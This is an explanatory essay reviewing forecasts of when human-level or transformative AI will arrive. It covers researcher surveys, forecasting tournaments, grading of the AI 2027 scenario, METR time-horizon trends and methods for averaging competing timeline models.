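Early polls are a less selective record of past forecasts. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive, and they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. About two-thirds of them gave dates that have now passed. In a 2005 survey, 26 technology experts gave a median of 2085 for AI that could functionally replicate a human brain. Participants at a 2011 conference on AGI gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI. Expected dates moved later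 and then earlier across these polls, but the groups answered different questions and the conference probably attracted enthusiasts.

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerated how widespread it had been.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions several times since 2016, which makes it possible to follow their opinion over time.

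| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported a date of 2059 for the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 survey's date as 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies 2060 for 2022. The date for full automation of labour moved earlier by even more, from 2164 to 2116.

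The last two surveys in the table were only fourteen months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between them. Some of the shift may also have come from asking different people, since AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023.

The 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year gap in 2023 between respondents who gave years and those who gave probabilities. Sarma and colleagues estimate that wording usually changes forecasts by 10 to 15 years. Since AI Impacts uses the same mixture of formats every time, wording does not explain why the date moved, but it does make the date very imprecise. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the respondents' curves and combining them both require judgement, so the analysts' choices add to the imprecision.

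About 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods argues that this probably caused little bias, partly because the invitation was vague about the topic. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Grace still recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

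AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The respondents publish at leading AI conferences, so this error is a good reason to distrust their later dates for harder milestones.

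### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

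| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated AI on all four questions. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6 per cent gives 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The four errors are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this worsened every score.

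The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less in 2024 than it did, and the median superforecaster's estimate of the carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year was 32 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the extended trend. These results give some support for using fitted models instead of intuition, although many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms.

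Members of the institute's standing panel have also underestimated AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one version of the set. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

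In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run average but is slower than the 4 to 4.5 months that the AI Futures Project's modellers estimated for the current doubling time. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, so the experts apparently expected progress to slow sharply.

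Another group of forecasters came much closer. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Late 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
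| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

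The forecasts were too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, too high on SWE-bench and public concern, and nearly exact on the other two measures. The revenue forecasts were low partly because the survey gave a starting figure that was several months old. But even if the forecasters had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed 3-fold growth, they would have predicted only about $19 billion.

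Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

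Forecasters' short-term accuracy doesn't show whose AGI dates to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much better AI must become before it can replace human workers.

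### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario contained enough numbers for people to check it against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted.

The accuracy of the story's predictions varied a lot. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons at 80 per cent reliability grew at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical simulation that matched the story's dates, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the team's original published graph, which contained an error.

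The 65 per cent figure also depends on the project's choice to average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, which the project considers less informative than AI's abilities. By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the grading, had more data and put the pace at about 75 per cent.

The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own predictions, which is a reason for caution, although they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction one of six labels, such as "Confirmed" or "Behind". AI agents gather the evidence, and the site's owner approves each change. Readers can inspect the evidence for each label, but the labels do not measure the overall pace of progress.

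As Todd notes, the story described the forecasters' most probable year, which was earlier than their median. Events should therefore be more likely to run behind the story than ahead of it, so a pace below 100 per cent does not show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

The project used the grading to adjust the story's dates. The story placed the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months after the grading, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the speed of research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the story, if METR's estimate was right. In February they had judged this effect to be behind schedule. The effect matters more for the dates than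 any other quantity in the story and is one of the hardest to measure.

### The 2025 time-horizon trend

METR's March 2025 forecast is easier to check. The best time horizon was then about one hour, and the long-run doubling time was about seven months. Twenty months later, in November 2026, the trend implied

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long as the earlier growth rate implied. Growing from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, so the average doubling time over the period was 4.2 months. At the earlier rate, the horizon would not have reached 27 hours until about the end of 2027.

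The two measurements used different tasks, and METR estimated rather than measured how long the longest new tasks take people. If these estimates were too high by a factor of 2.3, about the typical difference between people, the horizon would still be nearly 12 hours. The change of tasks makes the size of the forecast error uncertain but probably does not explain all of it.

The error came mainly from the choice of trend. Todd writes that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast about halfway between that rate and the earlier, slower one. Giving both rates some probability would have produced a wide distribution that included 27 hours.

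### Do forecasts drift in a predictable direction?

AGI forecasts can also be tested before AGI arrives, by checking whether forecasters revise them in a predictable direction. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives by some fixed date, such as 2040. If a forecaster uses evidence correctly, then

p today = expected value of p next year

Forecasters may make large revisions to a probability, but they should not expect those revisions to raise or lower it on average. For example, if a forecaster thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to raise the probability of AGI by a given date to 60 per cent or lower it to 20 per cent, today's probability should be 40 per cent. If the forecaster instead expects it to be 50 per cent on average next year, it should already be 50 per cent today.

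The rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. If the hazard is constant, the median wait never changes, so the median date moves one year later for every year that passes without AGI. If the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived, we should expect median dates to get later.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have mostly moved earlier. Across the surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went from 2061 to 2060 and then to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had shrunk from 50 years to about five as of 2025. In early 2026, they placed the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040.

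The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025 and has moved them earlier in each update since, including the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November 2026, Kokotajlo expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive sooner than the date he had forecast in April for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are not very independent, since forecasters all see the same new models and many read the same reports. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a wave of forecast revisions after METR's assessment of Anthropic, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

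If three groups each revise their forecast dates three times, and each revision is an independent coin toss between earlier and later, the chance that all nine move earlier is 1 in 512. If all three groups react to the same three pieces of news, the chance is 1 in 8. A run of revisions in one direction is even less surprising because people are more likely to ask whether forecasts drift after they have noticed such a run.

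Even a perfect forecaster can revise in the same direction many times in a row. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow drift, four years of rapid growth raised the probability of the fast drift from 50 per cent to 61, then 71, 79 and 86. The forecaster could not have predicted this run, because slow growth would have caused a run in the other direction. We have only one history of AI, so we cannot check whether upward and downward runs balance out.

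A better test asks the same people about a fixed date more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's expected impact on society in 2040 on a ten-point scale, then asked them again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all participants, 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point. A change in who answered can't explain these shifts, but this is only one round of revisions, made after months of rapid progress that everyone had seen.

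## Why models fitted to the same past give different dates

Past forecasts do not yet show which model to trust, and the main models' medians still range from early 2027 to after 2100. The table leaves out The Uncertain Future because its answer depended on the user.

| Model | Evidence | Milestone | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Grace and colleagues | Researchers' opinions | Machines outdo people at every task | 2023 | Median 2047 |
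| Roodman's stochastic equation | World output since 10,000 BCE | Output becomes infinite | 2020 | Median 2047 |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Computation in brains and evolution | A transformative model | 2020 | Median 2052 |
| Davidson's prior | Decades of research without AGI | AGI that costs no more than a human | 2021 | 8% by 2036, median after 2100 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's direct approach | Scaling laws for language models | AI papers that experts cannot tell from a scientist's | 2023 | Median about 2033 |
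| Davidson's takeoff model | Computing requirement, with research feedback | AGI | 2023 | Median 2043 |
| GATE | The same, with feedback through investment | AGI | 2025 | 2034 with median settings |
| Kwa's model | Growth in computation and algorithms | AI automates 99% of AI research | February 2026 | Median 2032 |
| METR's trend, extended at 3.6 months per doubling | Tests of AI on timed tasks | 50% success on tasks that take a person a year | November 2026 | September 2028 |
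| AI Futures Model, filtered by Lifland and colleagues | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

### Different milestones and real disagreements

The two dates of 2047 agree only by coincidence. One is for an explosion of world output and the other is for machines that outdo people at every task, and these could come decades apart. Many of the differences between dates don't show that the forecasts disagree, either. An AI that can take over research at an AI company may still be unable to do physical work, so a date of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher does not by itself contradict the survey.

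Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction websites have to ask questions that someone can eventually settle. The sites therefore use narrower definitions of AGI, which AI will probably meet sooner. This may help explain why the median forecast on Metaculus in early 2026 was about 2033, well before the date forecast in the survey.

The forecasts were also made at different times. Updating Davidson's takeoff model for recent growth in computation and improvements in algorithms moves its median from 2043 to around 2030, without changing its equations.

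Forecasts of similar milestones made at about the same time can still disagree. Cotra's biological anchors model and Davidson's prior came from the same organisation about a year apart, and both concern AI that could transform the economy. Epoch AI puts the probability by 2050 at 47 per cent for Cotra's model and 11 per cent for Davidson's. Cotra's model treats more computation as progress towards an estimated requirement, whereas Davidson's treats it as more trials, with the number needed to reach AGI unknown.

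Dates can differ even when the same people forecast the same milestone in the same month. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues tried several methods for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only histories that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
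| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation includes uncertainty in the parameters. The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further acceleration from automating more research. When the forecasters also required its histories to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those histories.

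The forecasters then gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at such research might still need slow-to-collect data from other fields. Faster research at Anthropic is therefore no reason to revise a forecast that already allowed for this obstacle. The AI Futures Model treats the step from automating AI research to matching experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as more AI research, so fast research brings both milestones closer.

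### What the ranges leave out

A range of dates from a single model usually covers process noise and parameter uncertainty, but not structural uncertainty. Suppose two models are equally likely to be right, with mean dates of 2032 and 2050 and a standard deviation of 5 years each. Each mean is 9 years from the overall mean of 2041, so the combined variance is

5² + 9² = 106

and the standard deviation is 10.3 years. About three-quarters of the variance comes from not knowing which model is right, and neither model's own range includes any of it.

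Cotra and Davidson each mixed several versions of their models, which captures some of this uncertainty, but the versions share other assumptions. Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress turned out too low, which made the dates from all her anchors too late.

Models also differ in the level of ability or computation they count as AGI. No data can locate this threshold before a system crosses it, so forecasters have to choose it. Cotra chose weights for her anchors, and Barnett and Besiroglu chose a length of text. The AI Futures Project chose a time horizon for the Automated Coder but admitted that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

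The faster effective compute grows, the less the choice of computing requirement affects the forecast date. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.6 years at the growth rate Cotra expected after 2025, but by only ten months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

Some thresholds are also easier to agree on than others. The AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide is clearer. Kokotajlo's guess of a 20-fold speed-up and the full model's median of 32-fold give dates only three and a half months apart at his doubling time.

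AGI is harder to place because AI's abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues note that an AI that beats people in 80 per cent of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 per cent require.

### War, regulation and the effect of forecasts

Most of the models also assume that nothing seriously interrupts AI development. Sarma and colleagues list possible interruptions, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. The Uncertain Future modeled catastrophes, but its timeline was still for a world without one.

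A planner has to put these possibilities back in. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 if governments do not intervene. If there is a 25 per cent chance that they will, and intervention would cut the chance of AGI to 20 per cent, the overall chance is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Forecasts can change what governments and companies do. Gordon Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. The American semiconductor industry used the law as a baseline for planning. Something similar may be happening in AI, since expectations of AGI attract investment, which many models use as an input. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most often publish the earliest dates, so their spending is not independent evidence for those dates.

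A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues used theirs to call for an industry-wide pause. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so nobody could score it if the pause succeeded.

If people respond predictably, a forecaster can allow for the response. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast lowers it by 2 points. Publishing 60 per cent would reduce the true chance to 48 per cent. The forecast that remains correct after publication satisfies

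p = 0.6 − 0.2p

which gives 50 per cent. In reality nobody knows the size of the response, or even whether an early date would do more to attract investment or to bring about regulation.

### Averaging the models

A forecaster who can't choose between models can average them. If model i has weight wᵢ and gives a probability Fᵢ(t) of AGI by year t, the average is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

where the weights add up to one. Suppose three models give a 5, 40 and 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2035.

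| Weights | Average |
|---|---|
| Equal | 42% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 27% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 57% |

The answer depends heavily on the weight given to each model. Bayes' rule can supply these weights only when the models gave different probabilities for something we have since observed, and until AGI arrives, the only such observation about it is that it has not arrived yet. If the three models started with equal weights and gave a 1, 10 and 40 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, its absence at that date would change the weights only modestly, to 40, 36 and 24 per cent.

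Outcomes other than the arrival of AGI are of limited use for comparing these models. Roodman's model forecasts world output, Cotra's forecasts the price of computation and the AI Futures Model forecasts the speed of research, so few observations test all three. A model could also forecast computing prices perfectly and still have the wrong threshold for AGI. Forecasters' scored track records do not determine how much weight each model should get either, because short-term accuracy has so far had little connection with long-term beliefs.

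Bayes' rule also assumes that one of the models is right. If all of them are wrong, their weights still add up to one, and more data will concentrate the weight on the least bad model.

Equal weights favour ideas that have been published in several versions. If the model that gives 80 per cent appeared in two nearly identical versions, the equal-weight average would rise from 42 to 51 per cent. Real models also overlap. Davidson's takeoff model takes its computing requirement from the biological anchors approach, and Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model. Treating these models as independent is a mistake, as it was for the inputs to The Uncertain Future.

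The combined forecast also depends on the method of averaging. Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds. In the example the odds are 0.053, 0.67 and 4, and the cube root of their product is 0.52, or a 34 per cent chance. This method gives extreme forecasts much more influence than ordinary averaging does. If the lowest forecast were 0.1 per cent instead of 5, the ordinary average would fall only to 40 per cent, but the geometric one would fall to 12.

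### Epoch AI's weights

In 2023 Epoch AI published a review in which eight staff members weighted ten forecasts. Five came from models, which they weighted by how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. These were Cotra's model, Davidson's model, a model based on Hanson's growth modes, a simulation of whole brain emulation and a model that extrapolates the discovery of the insights AI needs. The other five forecasts were based on judgement, and the staff weighted these separately by how well calibrated they expected each forecaster to be. One of these came from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests.

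| Forecast | Average weight | Range of individual weights | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 14–83% | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson's prior | 28% | 8–50% | 11% | After 2100 |
| Growth modes | 16% | 4–29% | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights | 3% | 0–15% | 8% | After 3000 |
| Brain emulation | 3% | 0–7% | 25% | 2064 |
| Average of the models | | | 27% | 2089 |
| Samotsvety | 40% | 24–55% | 60% | 2043 |
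| Metaculus | 23% | 14–40% | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's own forecast | 17% | 5–47% | 60% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | 12% | 2–25% | 44% | 2060 |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 8% | 1–18% | 40% | 2059 |
| Average of the judgements | | | 57% | 2045 |

The medians of the two averages are 44 years apart. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters who relied on judgement used information missing from the models, probably including recent progress in machine learning. They may also have read the models, so averaging all ten forecasts could count some evidence twice.

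The staff disagreed widely about how much weight each model deserved. Applying each person's weights to the models' probabilities for 2050 gives averages from 16 to 41 per cent. The staff were colleagues at one research group looking at the same five models, so other people would probably disagree more.

Epoch AI combined the models' forecasts using an ordinary average, reasoning that each model's weight is the probability that its assumptions are true. For the judgement-based forecasts it used the geometric mean of the odds, because each forecaster had already tried to consider everything. It warns that the choice of method affects the result even more than the weights do. This does not seem to be true of the models' forecasts for 2050, where the ordinary average gives 29 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds would give about 24 per cent.

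That 29 per cent is also slightly higher than the published 27, probably because Epoch AI averaged curves fitted to each forecast rather than averaging the stated probabilities. For 2030 the published average is 8 per cent, and the stated probabilities average 6. The forecasts are also for somewhat different milestones, so the averages do not describe the date of any single event.

### Are the numbers worth having?

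The best argument for explicit models is that people can find the models' errors. Lifland and colleagues could see that the speed-up at Anthropic contradicted their model because the model had given it such a low probability. A forecaster with only a vague expectation of fast progress could have counted the same news as a success. Critics can also change one assumption in an explicit model and see how far the forecast date moves.

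Critics reply that such models make guesses look more precise than they are. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computation as highly robust evidence about the direction of timelines but rate specific dates as weak, because the dates have no track record and are very sensitive to the inputs. They add that the calculations may hardly change the minds of people who start with different beliefs about the key inputs. The surprise at Anthropic also partly supports the critics, because Lifland and colleagues found several possible causes but could reach no strong conclusion about which part of their model had failed.

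Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do, instead of arguing about exact probabilities. This works for cheap precautions that make sense in almost any future. But choosing which expensive precautions to fund requires at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is.

The models therefore seem worth building, but their results should be rounded much more. A median of "February 2027" suggests accuracy to the month, but the same forecasters' other methods gave dates more than a year later.

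### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should adopt broad timelines rather than choose between short and long ones. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away.

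Ord's main argument against narrow forecasts is that well-informed people still disagree. Someone who makes a narrow forecast assumes there is almost no chance that people who disagree understand the question better, which is hard to justify when they are equally informed. He suggests that it would be reasonable to average the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, of when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably.

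Individual forecasts are often broad too. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to after 2050. He thought 2028 was the most likely year but gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo said "four years", most listeners would think he meant "three to five".

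Disagreement between models is a good reason not to quote a median alone, but it doesn't determine how broad a forecast should be. Some of the disagreement comes from models predicting different milestones, and averaging the models that share a milestone still requires choosing weights. A forecast can also be too broad. If AGI arrives in 2029, a forecaster who gave that year 20 per cent deserves a better score than one who gave it 4 per cent, and would have been more useful to anyone preparing for it.

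Ord applies broad timelines to career choices. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within the five years a book might take to have an effect. The book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value, and may still be the best use of the writer's time. This conclusion depends on his 1 in 5 estimate. If someone accepted the November forecast of a 35 to 65 per cent chance of expert-level AI before 2028, and thought such AI would make the book useless, they would expect the book to keep at most 35 to 65 per cent of its value.

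Replies to the essay mostly accepted the uncertainty but disputed what people should do about it. Preparing for an early arrival may deserve more effort than its probability alone would justify, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. Much of that work would still be useful if AI arrived late. Ord agrees that governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer to produce results.

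Another objection is that the milestone is vague. Ord's examples of transformative change include AI becoming capable of taking over from humanity, half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, and technological progress doubling in speed. These could happen years apart, so the vagueness may account for some of the breadth of his forecast. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below even though they cannot say exactly when they have entered it. Forecasts of a more precise milestone would be easier to score, but planners would then have to forecast how long before or after it the changes they care about will come.
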